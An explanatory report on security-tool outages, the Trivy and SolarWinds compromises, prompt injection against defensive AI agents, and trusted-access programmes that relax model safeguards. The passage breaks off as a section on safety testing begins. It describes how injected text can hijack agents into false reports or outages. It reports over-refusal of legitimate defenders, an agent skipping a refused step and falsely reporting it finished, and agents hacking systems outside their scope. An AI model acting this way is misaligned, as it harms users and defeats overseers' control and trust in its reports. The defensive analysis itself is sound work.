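The company also ended the lighter release procedure. CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small group of computers first and then to larger and larger groups, waiting after each step. Engineers can reverse a release if it causes crashes, slow performance or a jump in false positives. Counting false positives would also help detect a faulty AI model, which might make bad decisions without crashing anything.

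Customers gained more control over where and when they receive new rules. A hospital, for example, can update its office computers before those in its operating theatres. But a customer that waits longer is exposed to new attacks for longer, and it usually knows less than CrowdStrike about how urgent a rule is. If nearly every customer chose to wait for others to go first, the early stages would contain too few machines to reveal a fault. CrowdStrike can do some of the early testing on its own computers, but they won't have all the unusual software that customers run.

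Microsoft then extended staged release to other security companies through its partnership with them, the Microsoft Virus Initiative. Under the practices it announced for members, "all security product updates must be gradual", with monitoring at each stage. If members comply, this removes the exemption for detection rules. But Microsoft competes with these companies, so an outside auditor would be better placed to check that it applies the release conditions evenly.

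### Moving security software out of the kernel

Staging limits how many computers a faulty update reaches. Microsoft is also trying to reduce the damage such an update can do to each one. The platform it had previewed privately with a few vendors became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026).

With the new platform, Windows itself monitors activity such as changes to files, running programs and system settings. It notifies the security product, which runs in user mode and can have the activity blocked, so the vendor needs less kernel code of its own. If a security product or one of its rules causes a problem during startup, Windows has ways to restore the system.

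Eight vendors have announced products that will use the platform. Sophos and Bitdefender plan to release theirs by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike expects to follow in the first quarter of 2027, when Microsoft's Defender will still be in preview. Cimpanu (2026) reports in *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* that the products will rely much less on kernel drivers but will not leave the kernel entirely. CrowdStrike's chief technology innovation officer, Alex Ionescu, described the platform as a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" in Falcon, so a fault in Falcon's kernel driver could still crash a computer more than two years after the outage.

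CrowdStrike warned in 2024 that Windows needed a lot of work before a robust security product could work without a kernel driver. Microsoft and its partners have to rebuild the connections between Windows and these products without making the products slower or easier to evade, so slow progress does not necessarily mean that vendors are stalling.

If Falcon had run entirely in user mode in July 2024, the same error would probably have crashed Falcon and left Windows running. Customers would have lost protection until Falcon restarted, but airlines could have kept checking in passengers. Companies could also have installed the corrected rules over the network instead of sending someone to each machine. Microsoft has developed a feature called Quick Machine Recovery to remotely repair computers that cannot start.

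Moving security software out of the kernel would not prevent every outage of this kind. In 2010, McAfee also knocked out millions of computers, according to Fortune. Its antivirus software had mistaken an essential Windows file for a virus. Software running in user mode can make the same mistake if it has permission to block or remove files. Staged release would limit the damage in both cases, so it is the more general remedy.

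### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, a series of outages raised the question of how fast organisations can safely install security fixes. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase and Apple had problems the following week. The companies and the government said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures.

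The US National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network for classified communications on 17 November, during what it called "scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the outage to patching that followed an October alert about flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. He told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" as expected. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reported that the agency had to stagger employees' arrivals because logging in put the most strain on the network. The network appeared to be working again by 20 November, according to *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

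Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that AI had helped to find the PHP flaws, and Clayton said that AI was making it quicker to identify vulnerabilities in general. But Matishak wrote that it was still unknown whether AI or people had found the vulnerability that led to the NSA's maintenance. AI may therefore have contributed to the outage by creating more urgent repair work, but nobody has suggested that an AI system broke the network.

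It is also unclear whether the NSA skipped any of its normal checks. It may have tried the patches on part of the network first and still missed the problem, or it may have judged the flaws too dangerous to leave open during a longer trial. Without knowing which, one cannot blame the outage on a lighter procedure for defensive changes.

However, pressure to use lighter procedures is likely to grow. Senator Mark Warner said that AI was pushing companies and agencies to patch vulnerabilities "immediately, often all at once", on systems that were not built for that pace, according to ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026). Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle particularly with ageing computer systems. An organisation with one urgent patch has time to watch a test group for a day, but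 one with twenty in a week has to run several trials at once, and when a machine fails, its engineers may not know which patch to withdraw.

Microsoft's outage on 11 November shows why staged releases alone are not enough. The company traced it partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun deploying over the summer, but which caused an outage only when the company upgraded its servers months later. Microsoft has not said what the fix was for, so it may have had nothing to do with security. But CrowdStrike's missing input similarly went unnoticed for five months, and in both cases a later change exposed an existing fault. Organisations therefore also need a quick way to reverse old changes, and a way to restart their machines when the network that normally delivers repairs is down.

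## Security tools taken over by attackers

CrowdStrike accidentally crashed its customers' computers through an update, and an attacker who takes control of a security tool's updates can use the same trusted channel to do harm deliberately. In March 2026 attackers did this to Trivy, a free program that many organisations use to check software for known vulnerabilities. For several hours, many people who ran Trivy got a version that stole their passwords and keys and then scanned as usual. One stolen key let the attackers copy data from the European Commission's web hosting service.

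Trivy finds flaws by looking them up in a list, so it is not an AI system. But AI security agents often have similar access, and an attacker may be able to hijack an agent without first breaking into its vendor's systems.

### What Trivy could reach

A vulnerability scanner such as Trivy compares the parts of a program with lists of known flaws. If researchers find a flaw in the library that an online shop's website uses to resize photographs, Trivy can detect that library in the shop's software and warn the programmers to update it.

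Many companies run the scanner inside their build system, which automatically assembles, tests and publishes software whenever a programmer changes it. A build system holds many credentials. The shop's build system might have a key to the cloud account that hosts the website, a password for the registry that stores finished programs, and a token for editing the source code.

A vulnerability scanner such as Trivy only needs to read the software it scans, and may need a password to fetch it. But if it runs in the same environment as the rest of the build, it can probably read every credential there. CrowdStrike's driver had deep access to one computer at a time, whereas Trivy could often read keys to other systems that it had no need to access.

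### How the attackers took over its releases

Aqua Security, a company that also sells commercial security products, maintains Trivy. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the attack had several stages:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late February | Attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated release process and stole a privileged access token. |
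| 1 March | The Trivy team disclosed the theft and replaced its credentials, but missed some. |
| 19 March | The attackers used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy and to alter nearly all existing versions of its main add-on for build systems. The team noticed about three hours later. |
| 20 March | The team published a list of safe versions and advice for users. |
| 22 March | The attackers got back in, published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal code public. |

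The security company ARMO (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent carried out the February theft, but Aqua's timeline refers only to "attackers". Aqua considers the criminal group TeamPCP a plausible culprit because the malware contained the group's name, though someone else could have put it there.

Aqua says the 19 March attack was contained within about three hours, but customers were at risk for longer. The official advisory, reproduced in Docker's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), puts the exposure from the altered add-on at about 12 hours. The second round lasted about ten hours on Docker Hub, a site where programmers download ready-made software. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned that customers who had asked for the "latest" version might also have received malicious code.

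### Why customers ran the malicious versions

A build system usually identifies a tool by a version label, and the tool's publisher can change which code a label refers to. The attackers changed the old labels to refer to malicious code. A cautious company that had stayed on a version from 2021 could therefore receive code written in March 2026 without changing any settings.

The malicious code ran before the normal scan, which still produced the expected output, so the results showed no sign of the attack. GitHub, where many programmers store and build their code, displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered versions. Aqua suspects that the attackers locked those versions deliberately after changing them.

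Customers had sensible reasons to accept updates automatically. A scanner is not much use if it can't detect recently discovered flaws, and security experts routinely advise people to update promptly. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, found that the European Commission had received a compromised version of Trivy "through normal software update channels".

Some organisations had also approved whole groups of publishers in advance. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many free software projects, had let its projects use any GitHub add-on from a "verified creator", according to its *Trivy Security Incident* (2026). It withdrew that permission after the attack. Verification can confirm that an account belongs to Aqua, but that doesn't help when an attacker is publishing from Aqua's account.

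Aqua now tells users to identify the add-on by a fingerprint instead of a label. The fingerprint is a long number computed from the code, so any change to the code produces a different number and the build system rejects the altered version. But fixes no longer install automatically. Someone has to review and approve each new version, and a small company may not do it.

Companies can also wait before adopting a new version. A company that always waited a day would have avoided the malicious version of 19 March, which was available for only about three hours. But waiting would not have helped against the altered labels, because those versions seemed to be years old, so a company also needs fingerprints for old versions.

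Aqua took similar precautions with its paid product, which, as far as the company can tell, was not compromised. Aqua builds it separately from the free version, with different credentials, and adds new Trivy features only after a delay and a security review. Users of the free version generally had no such protection.

Delaying updates can leave security tools less able to catch new threats, which is why CrowdStrike released updates quickly. The drawback is probably modest for a scanner like Trivy, because its list of known flaws is separate from the program. A company could download the list daily and update the program rarely. It should still test the list, since CrowdStrike's faulty file was also data rather than program code.

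### The harm to Trivy's users

The European Commission is the best-documented victim. On 19 March the attackers obtained a key to one of its accounts at Amazon Web Services, which hosts the europa.eu websites. CERT-EU has "high confidence" that they got it through Trivy. The dates match, the malware searched for this type of key, and the Commission was running a compromised version of Trivy at the time.

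The key also gave the attackers management rights over other Commission accounts, although CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers had used these rights. They searched for more credentials and created a second key for an existing user to make detection harder. The Commission's security centre received its first alerts on 24 March, five days after the theft, and shut the attackers out the next day.

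By then the attackers had copied about 92 gigabytes of compressed data related to the websites of up to 71 clients of the hosting service, including 42 within the Commission and at least 29 other EU bodies. On 28 March a different group, ShinyHunters, published all of it. The data included names, email addresses and nearly 52,000 files connected with outgoing email. Most of these files were automatic notifications with little content, but some may have contained messages from members of the public. The attackers did not alter any websites or take them offline.

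The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which monitors cyberattacks, called the Commission the highest-profile government victim to date. Mercor, an AI company, was the first victim in the wider campaign to come forward. LiteLLM, a software project that connects programs to AI models, resumed its releases only after a forensic audit. Aqua also warned that attackers were using stolen credentials to spread malware through npm, a public collection of software packages. Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the victims, and a company that did not keep its build logs may never learn whether it was affected.

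### What would have limited the damage

The Trivy team apologised, and itaysk (2026), writing on its behalf in *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, admitted that the team had concentrated on the product and "failed to adequately protect its supply chain". The team replaced all its credentials, restricted access, made published versions harder to change, and added monitoring of the release process. It also gave users tools to check that downloads are genuine. Outside experts investigated the attack and reviewed the project's security.

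These changes make another takeover less likely, but customers still have to limit what a hijacked scanner could steal. CERT-EU advises them to give each build system only the permissions it needs and to watch for unusual behaviour such as connections to unknown addresses.

In the example of the online shop, the programmers could run the scan in a separate environment that contains a copy of the software but no keys. After the scan, a step in another environment would use the cloud key to publish the website. A malicious scanner could still steal the shop's source code, but not the key to its customer database. The change would take a few days of engineering work and make builds slightly slower.

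It is less clear that customers trusted Trivy *because* it was a security tool. Build systems run many ordinary add-ons with the same labels and the same access, and a hijacked text-formatting add-on could have stolen the same keys. The missing precautions were basic ones that customers should apply to any outside program in a build system. A security tool's reputation may make people slower to apply them, but the evidence from Trivy does not settle this. The European Commission's exclusion of cybersecurity tools from the AI Act's high-risk category is irrelevant here because Trivy is not AI.

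### SolarWinds Orion and the antivirus exclusions

In an older case, customers had been advised to exempt a monitoring product from a specific security check. SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold the product, Orion, which monitored and managed computer networks. Its main job was to keep networks running, so it is a borderline example of a protective system. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, explained that administrators commonly gave Orion "pervasive privileges, making it a valuable target". Orion needed to see every part of a network, and many of the accounts it used for this had extensive powers.

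Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds and added a backdoor to Orion updates that the company released between March and June 2020. *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, cites SolarWinds' chief executive as dating the break-in to as early as January 2019. SolarWinds signed the updates with its own digital certificate, so customers' computers accepted them as genuine. Nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, and GAO says the intruders then spied on a much smaller group that included federal agencies. In November 2020, the security company FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems and traced it to Orion. In December, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the product.

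Krebs on Security (2020) reported that security software may have missed the malicious code partly because of SolarWinds' own advice. The company had warned on a support page that its products might not work properly unless customers exempted those products' folders from antivirus scans. TechTarget also found the advice on SolarWinds' website.

Such advice usually has a practical reason. Antivirus software sometimes blocks harmless files, and constant scanning slows a busy server. If the blocked file belongs to the program that monitors the network, staff may miss a real fault. Makers of ordinary server software, such as databases, often recommend similar exclusions.

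Scanning probably would not have stopped the attack in its first weeks. The malicious code was new, validly signed and well hidden, and FireEye, a company that specializes in detecting intrusions, took months to find it. But antivirus companies can add a new threat to their products within hours of learning about it, and after that the exclusion could only help the attackers. CISA also found that the same intruders had used other routes, such as guessed passwords, so some victims would have been breached even without Orion.

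SolarWinds has since changed its advice. In the January 2025 revision of *Files and directories to exclude from antivirus scanning for Orion Platform products* (2018), it describes exclusions as "not necessary" and tells customers to assess files before exempting them. Orion may have improved since, but the change suggests that many customers could have managed without a permanent exclusion.

### AI agents that read hostile material

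In both cases the attackers had to break into the publisher first. With an AI agent they might be able to skip that step, because prompt injection only requires getting the agent to read the right text.

The owners of many AI agents can reduce this risk by controlling what the agents read. A company might restrict an agent that answers questions about holiday allowance to documents from its own personnel department. A defensive agent, however, has to read text that attackers may have written. If it checks outside code for malware, the author of the code may be the attacker. Even the company's own logs contain text that outsiders chose, such as the user name entered in a failed login. Filtering out everything suspicious beforehand would remove the material the agent is meant to examine.

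The damage from a successful injection depends mostly on what the agent is able to do next:

| What the agent may do | What an attacker could gain by hijacking it |
|---|---|
| Write a report for a person | A false report, such as one that describes malicious code as safe |
| Run commands on a disposable computer with no credentials | A false report, and the use of that computer until someone deletes it |
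| Run commands on a programmer's own computer | The programmer's files, passwords and access to company systems |
| Suspend accounts and disconnect machines | An outage at a time of the attacker's choosing |

A security agent may need to run commands to find out whether a flaw is real, for example by building the program and trying it. An agent that can only read will miss some flaws and raise more false alarms, so there is constant pressure to give it more freedom.

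A hijacked agent's actions may also be hard for investigators to recognize, because the agent uses its own account and normal tools, and its commands look much like ordinary security work. The malicious version of Trivy was similarly hard for users to recognize because it still completed its scan.

Prompt injection normally reaches fewer victims than a poisoned update because it affects only those whose agents read the text. But an attacker who hid instructions in a popular software library could reach every company whose agent inspected it. Companies are most likely to inspect a library when they are worried about it, so an attacker might also start a rumour that the library contained a flaw.

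### Whether to keep such agents out of critical settings

In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, reported that attackers could turn AI agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI against users who asked the agents to check outside code for security problems. The agents' safeguards did not prevent this. AI Now concluded that organisations should not use AI agents in sensitive contexts "such as cyber defense, national security, and critical infrastructure".

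AI Now mainly argues that the weakness comes from the design of language models, so a vendor can block the attacks it knows about, but an attacker can always look for another wording. AI Now also doubts that human approval solves the problem. A person who has approved forty harmless commands in an afternoon may barely read the next one. The Patriot crews had similarly learned to trust a system that was usually right.

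One reply is that a company can contain a hijacked agent even if it can't prevent the hijacking. Engineers already contain suspected malware by opening it on an isolated computer, watching what it does, and then erasing the machine. An agent that reviews code could work on a similar computer, with no credentials and no internet connection. An attacker who took over the agent would find little to steal and have no way to send it out.

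AI Now accepts that limiting an agent's autonomy may reduce opportunities for attack, but expects organisations to struggle to eliminate the problem. It is right, because isolating the agent does not make its reports trustworthy. A hijacked agent could still report that a malicious library is safe, and a busy company might install it. The company could let the agent add checks but never remove them. If the agent flagged a library, a human expert would review it, and if the agent approved one, the usual checks would still apply. Companies might resist this partly because the agent would save them less labour.

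Isolation is harder for an agent that has to act on live systems. The agent at the hypothetical waterworks needs the power to disconnect computers, but its owner could still separate reading from acting. The AI would read the logs and send a short verdict, in a fixed format, to a simple program that could disconnect at most two machines an hour and could never disconnect the server behind the chlorine controls. An attacker who fooled the AI could still take two office computers offline, as in the attack Enriquez describes, but could not cut off the operators' view of the chlorine system.

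Someone has to write those limits carefully, and they will sometimes get in the way. In a real attack that spreads to fifty machines in ten minutes, a limit of two an hour would be disastrous unless staff could raise it quickly. The utility can sensibly weigh that danger against the danger of an attacker taking over the tool only if it knows how often each is likely to arise.

AI Now's blanket advice seems too broad. A demonstration shows that an attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed against a well-isolated agent, or how many real vulnerabilities defenders would miss without AI. Attackers will keep using AI whatever defenders decide, which is partly why AI companies are giving vetted defenders more capable models. AI Now's narrower advice is easier to defend. It recommends against any agent that reads untrusted material if the agent can run arbitrary commands, can reach security-critical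 systems, or produces output that people rely on for security decisions. The first two conditions describe an agent that isn't isolated, but the third would also rule out many isolated agents unless their owners checked each report before relying on it.

### What the attackers were after

The attackers' code in Trivy left the scan working while it searched for credentials to cloud services and databases. It also searched for cryptocurrency wallets, which have nothing to do with finding vulnerabilities. Within days, investigators found a parallel compromise of a second security scanner, KICS. The Russian intruders likewise used Orion to get into networks, then moved on to more powerful accounts that let them impersonate employees and read their email. Attackers valued these tools for their access, and a backup program or build tool with the same access would have served them just as well.

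## Fewer safeguards for vetted cyber defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI block many hacking-related requests to their public AI models, but their trusted access programmes relax these blocks for security workers whose identities the companies have checked. Defenders in these programmes have found thousands of serious software flaws. The assumption behind the programmes, that a model with fewer safeguards is safe with a vetted user, is only partly right. Vetting gives an AI company a fair idea of what a customer intends, but it can't stop someone from stealing the customer's account or the model from making a mistake.

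The exemption is easy to isolate at Anthropic because two of its products differ mainly in their safeguards. The company sells Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and reserves Claude Mythos 5.2 for vetted customers, but they are "the same underlying model", according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### Why filters block defenders

To fix a flaw in a web server, an engineer might ask an AI model to find it and write code proving that an attacker could use it. A criminal might send the same request in order to break in. A filter that sees only the text has to let both requests through or block both. Anthropic has mostly chosen to block them. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work", although programmers can still use those models to review their own code and patch known flaws.

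Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often AI models refuse genuine defenders. They collected 2,390 requests from a competition in which students protect live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The three models they studied refused 291 of them, or 12.2 per cent. The rate varied a lot with the task:

| Task | Requests refused |
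|---|---:|
| System hardening (closing off ways into a computer) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Refusal rates also varied with wording. The models refused 30.5 per cent of requests that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 per cent of the rest. They refused students more often when the students said they were authorised, for instance by writing that they were on the defending team (21.8 per cent against 11.6). When the researchers removed these claims, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7 per cent. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to treat such claims as unreliable because attackers make them too.

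Anyone can type that they are authorised, so the claim alone is weak evidence and somebody has to check it outside the conversation. This is a good argument for trusted access. The need is greater for AI agents because a student can reword a refused request, but an agent working alone might skip the refused step and report that it had finished the job.

The exact percentages deserve less weight. The three models dated from 2024, and the researchers counted vague advice as a refusal. The overall rate implies that only about one request in twenty contained attack terms and a similar share claimed authorisation, so each comparison depends on perhaps 150 such requests or fewer.

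In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders still faced high refusal rates. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gave results from the company's own test of advanced security requests. Its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 per cent of them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for approved defenders, completed 95.0 per cent. OpenAI filled the test with especially risky tasks, such as bypassing logins, so most defenders would face far fewer refusals in their normal work.

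### Who gets access, and on what terms

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 with organisations it had picked itself. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they included Apple, Microsoft, CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. All of them could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. In June the company added about 150 organisations. It estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

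In October, Anthropic expanded a second scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which any security team can apply to join. Anthropic is moving Glasswing's members into the program's top tier, and according to its *Cyber Verification Program*, they don't need new approval for current models.

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now runs it under the name Daybreak. It aimed early on for a much larger membership, and *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes a plan to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, using criteria as objective and automatic as possible. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that individuals could verify themselves with a photo of a government ID, but OpenAI's best security tools still required a separate application.

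Anthropic and OpenAI publish their current terms on their help pages:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations for all three tiers, individuals for the lowest | Organisations for both tiers, individuals for the lower |
| Vetting | Identity or business checks; proof of security work for the middle tier; US government involvement in the top one | Identity checks and a review of the intended work; stronger verification for the upper tier |
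| What the company relaxes | Blocks on malware analysis in the lowest tier, on developing exploits in the middle one, and on testing critical infrastructure in the top one | Refusals by some general models in the lower tier; refusals by more models, plus access to specialised ones, in the upper |
| Limits on use | No extortion, mass destruction of data or physical damage; separate approval for serving customers | Only systems the user owns or has permission to test; no use on behalf of customers |
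| Records | Anthropic keeps data for monitoring, with some exemptions | OpenAI monitors use and does not waive data retention by default |
| Who can end access | Anthropic, "in our sole discretion", if it sees a breach of its policies | OpenAI, for example if an individual does not meet its account security rules |

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what each access level unlocks by comparing how three versions of a model handled a known flaw in React, software for building websites. The ordinary version refused to write code that exploited the flaw. The version for vetted defenders wrote the code but would not use it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, built a tool for attacking the site and tried it on a local copy. OpenAI's request named a web address but did not mention who owned it or whether the owner had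 agreed. At that level, the company relies mainly on approving the right customers and monitoring what they do.

Members also accept scrutiny that ordinary customers do not face. In its upper two tiers, Anthropic requires background checks, devices that the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network connections. It also caps these tiers at 75 and 25 users. OpenAI requires individual members to use a physical security key. The programmes therefore replace some safeguards with others, which CrowdStrike did not do when it sent out threat-detection rules with lighter checks.

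However, some of the new safeguards are weaker than they look. Anthropic largely relies on organisations to attest that they have the required controls. It also lets customers who were already exempt from data retention keep that exemption until Anthropic finishes a system for monitoring data that customers store themselves. If one of those customers misused a model, Anthropic would have much less data to examine afterwards.

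Outsiders can read the rules and confirm some results when a software maker announces a fix. But neither company publishes on its help pages how many applicants it has rejected, how many members it has caught breaking the rules, or how many accounts thieves have taken over. Without these figures, outsiders can't estimate how often the vetting fails. The public would mostly depend on the AI company or its customer to disclose misuse.

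### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It found another in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. By early June, Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

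OpenAI has comparable results. It used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and Google fixed the more serious one. The model's successor, GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November 2026, found 81 previously unknown flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser that Mozilla classed as high severity. Mozilla released fixes, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

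The same model wrote working exploits for 948 of 1,724 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A working exploit helps defenders confirm that a flaw is real and decide which reports to deal with first, but an attacker can use it to break in. OpenAI rated the new model's hacking ability as Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited the model to a few approved customers for fear of misuse.

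The number of flaws discovered overstates the benefit, because a flaw endangers people until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Anthropic wrote in June that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. In October, Anthropic (2026) admitted that despite all the flaws its partners had found, "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". A programme that finds flaws faster than people can patch them also creates a long list of unpatched flaws, which is worth stealing and so needs protection.

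### The executive order of June 2026

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, promotes the use of advanced AI for defence. It requires the cybersecurity agency CISA to help public bodies and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm reported ones, and decide which patches go out first. This may prove the most useful part of the order, since patching is the bottleneck.

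The order imposes few checks. Officials must develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order does not authorise any licensing requirement.

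When the government receives a model, the order calls for protection against insiders who might misuse it. It sets no similar condition for the hospitals, utilities and companies that receive the model next. It also doesn't require anyone to keep logs, report misuse or let an outsider inspect the vetting. The administration argues that heavy regulation would hold back American innovation, and a supporter of the order could add that criminals will not apply for licences. This is a fair objection to a slow approval process, but keeping logs would not delay anyone.

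Ten days later, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because other public models could find the same flaws without one. The government later lifted the controls, but defenders had lost access to Mythos with almost no warning.

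The order promised not to create a licensing system, but this gave defenders little assurance of access because officials could still decide who used a model. According to Anthropic, officials did so without giving details of their concern. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

### What vetting leaves unprotected

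The case for trusted access rests on the assumption that the user's intentions are the main source of danger, which is reasonable for many requests. A hospital's security team does not want to attack its own patients' records, so once Anthropic knows it is dealing with that team, refusing to analyse a virus protects nobody.

But a thief who takes over the team's account inherits its approval. Both companies guard against this with security keys, which make a stolen password much less useful. Programs that connect to a model are harder to protect because they usually hold a digital key of their own. Anthropic's lowest tier allows such keys until 15 December 2026 if they expire within seven days, and its higher tiers already bar them. After the attack on Trivy, the intruders could use the European Commission's cloud key for about six days before its security centre shut them out, so a seven-day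 limit would not have stopped them.

An insider can misuse approved access without stealing anything. Anthropic advises large organisations to give access only to people who do security work. On its Team plan for smaller groups, however, it cannot limit access to particular users, so approval for one security specialist also covers colleagues who do other work. Larger programmes will include more untrustworthy people even if the vetting is excellent. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need advanced security tools. If 200,000 people had access and 99.9 per cent were honest, there would still be 200 dishonest users.

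A model can cause harm even when its user is honest and careful. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry additional risks, "whether from misuse or misalignment". Misalignment here means that the model may do something its user did not want. For example, a company might ask an agent to test one server, and the agent might break into a neighbouring one because that was the easiest way to finish the task. OpenAI's passport checks on users don't prevent this. They also don't prevent an attacker from hijacking the agent through text it reads, and a hijacked agent is more useful to the attacker if it seldom refuses.

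OpenAI also recommends that customers guard against these errors by running security work on isolated computers and having a separate tool review risky actions before the agent carries them out. It trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay "within the scope that researchers set", according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. These measures limit what the model does, whoever is using it, so they cover cases that vetting cannot. But OpenAI only encourages customers to adopt some of them, though it could require them for access.

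AI companies could verify the target as well as the user. Anthropic already asks customers who reach its models through a cloud provider to run a command proving that they administer the account. A customer could similarly prove that it controls a website by publishing a code there, and the AI company could block attacks on any address the customer had not registered. This would suit a firm testing its own systems. It would be less useful to a researcher who studies other people's software, and it would not stop an insider from attacking an employer's registered systems.

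### Companies as gatekeepers

Critics object that these programmes let two companies decide who may defend themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. Even public bodies needed Anthropic's agreement. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received access in the June expansion.

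OpenAI made much the same criticism when it expanded its own programme in April, arguing that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Yet OpenAI now considers, among other things, an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is a largely subjective test. It also reserves GPT-6 Cyber for organisations that have received further approval.

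Anthropic makes judgements that would normally fall to a government. It considers whether a foreign state could force an applicant to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. It reviews every applicant for the top tier with the US government, so a European company that tests power grids may need the US government's goodwill to get top-tier access. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic's help page mentions no appeal outside the company.

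The companies also have a commercial interest in these decisions. Anthropic sells Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and can run on Mythos. Anthropic also decides whether other security firms may offer customers services built on the same models. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers give the model their own instructions. That restriction has good safety reasons, since Anthropic would not know who was giving those instructions, but a rival could not easily tell whether safety was the only reason.

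Small software projects may lose the most. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that restricted access protects companies that can afford it but leaves the volunteers who maintain the free software they rely on to face automated attacks. Anthropic has tried to address this by accepting individual maintainers into its lowest tier and offering free scans to open-source projects. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, it also promised $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. A volunteer with a day job may still struggle to find time to act on the scan results.

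Even so, open access is not the better choice for the most capable models. If OpenAI had given everyone a model that could exploit more than half of a large set of Linux flaws, criminals would have had it the same day as the people writing the patches. The advantage of a restricted release is temporary. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Someone has to choose who gets this head start, which is valuable if defenders use it to fix flaws.

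Someone other than the seller could oversee the vetting. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually be the best home for work like Glasswing's. Such a body could publish common criteria, hear appeals from rejected applicants and count vetting failures. It would probably be slower than Anthropic, which aims to decide on applications to its lowest tier within two days, so it might do better to review a sample of the companies' decisions than to make each one itself.

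## Safety tests run with safeguards switched off

Safety testers often run AI models with even fewer safeguards than vetted cyber defenders get, to find out the worst a model could do. In July 2026, agents that a British government institute was testing tried to get malicious code into a real software project, and agents at OpenAI broke into another company. In October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. The two July tests needed models that would not refuse to hack, but the testers had done too little to stop them from hacking outsiders, which the tests did not require.

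### Why testers remove safeguards

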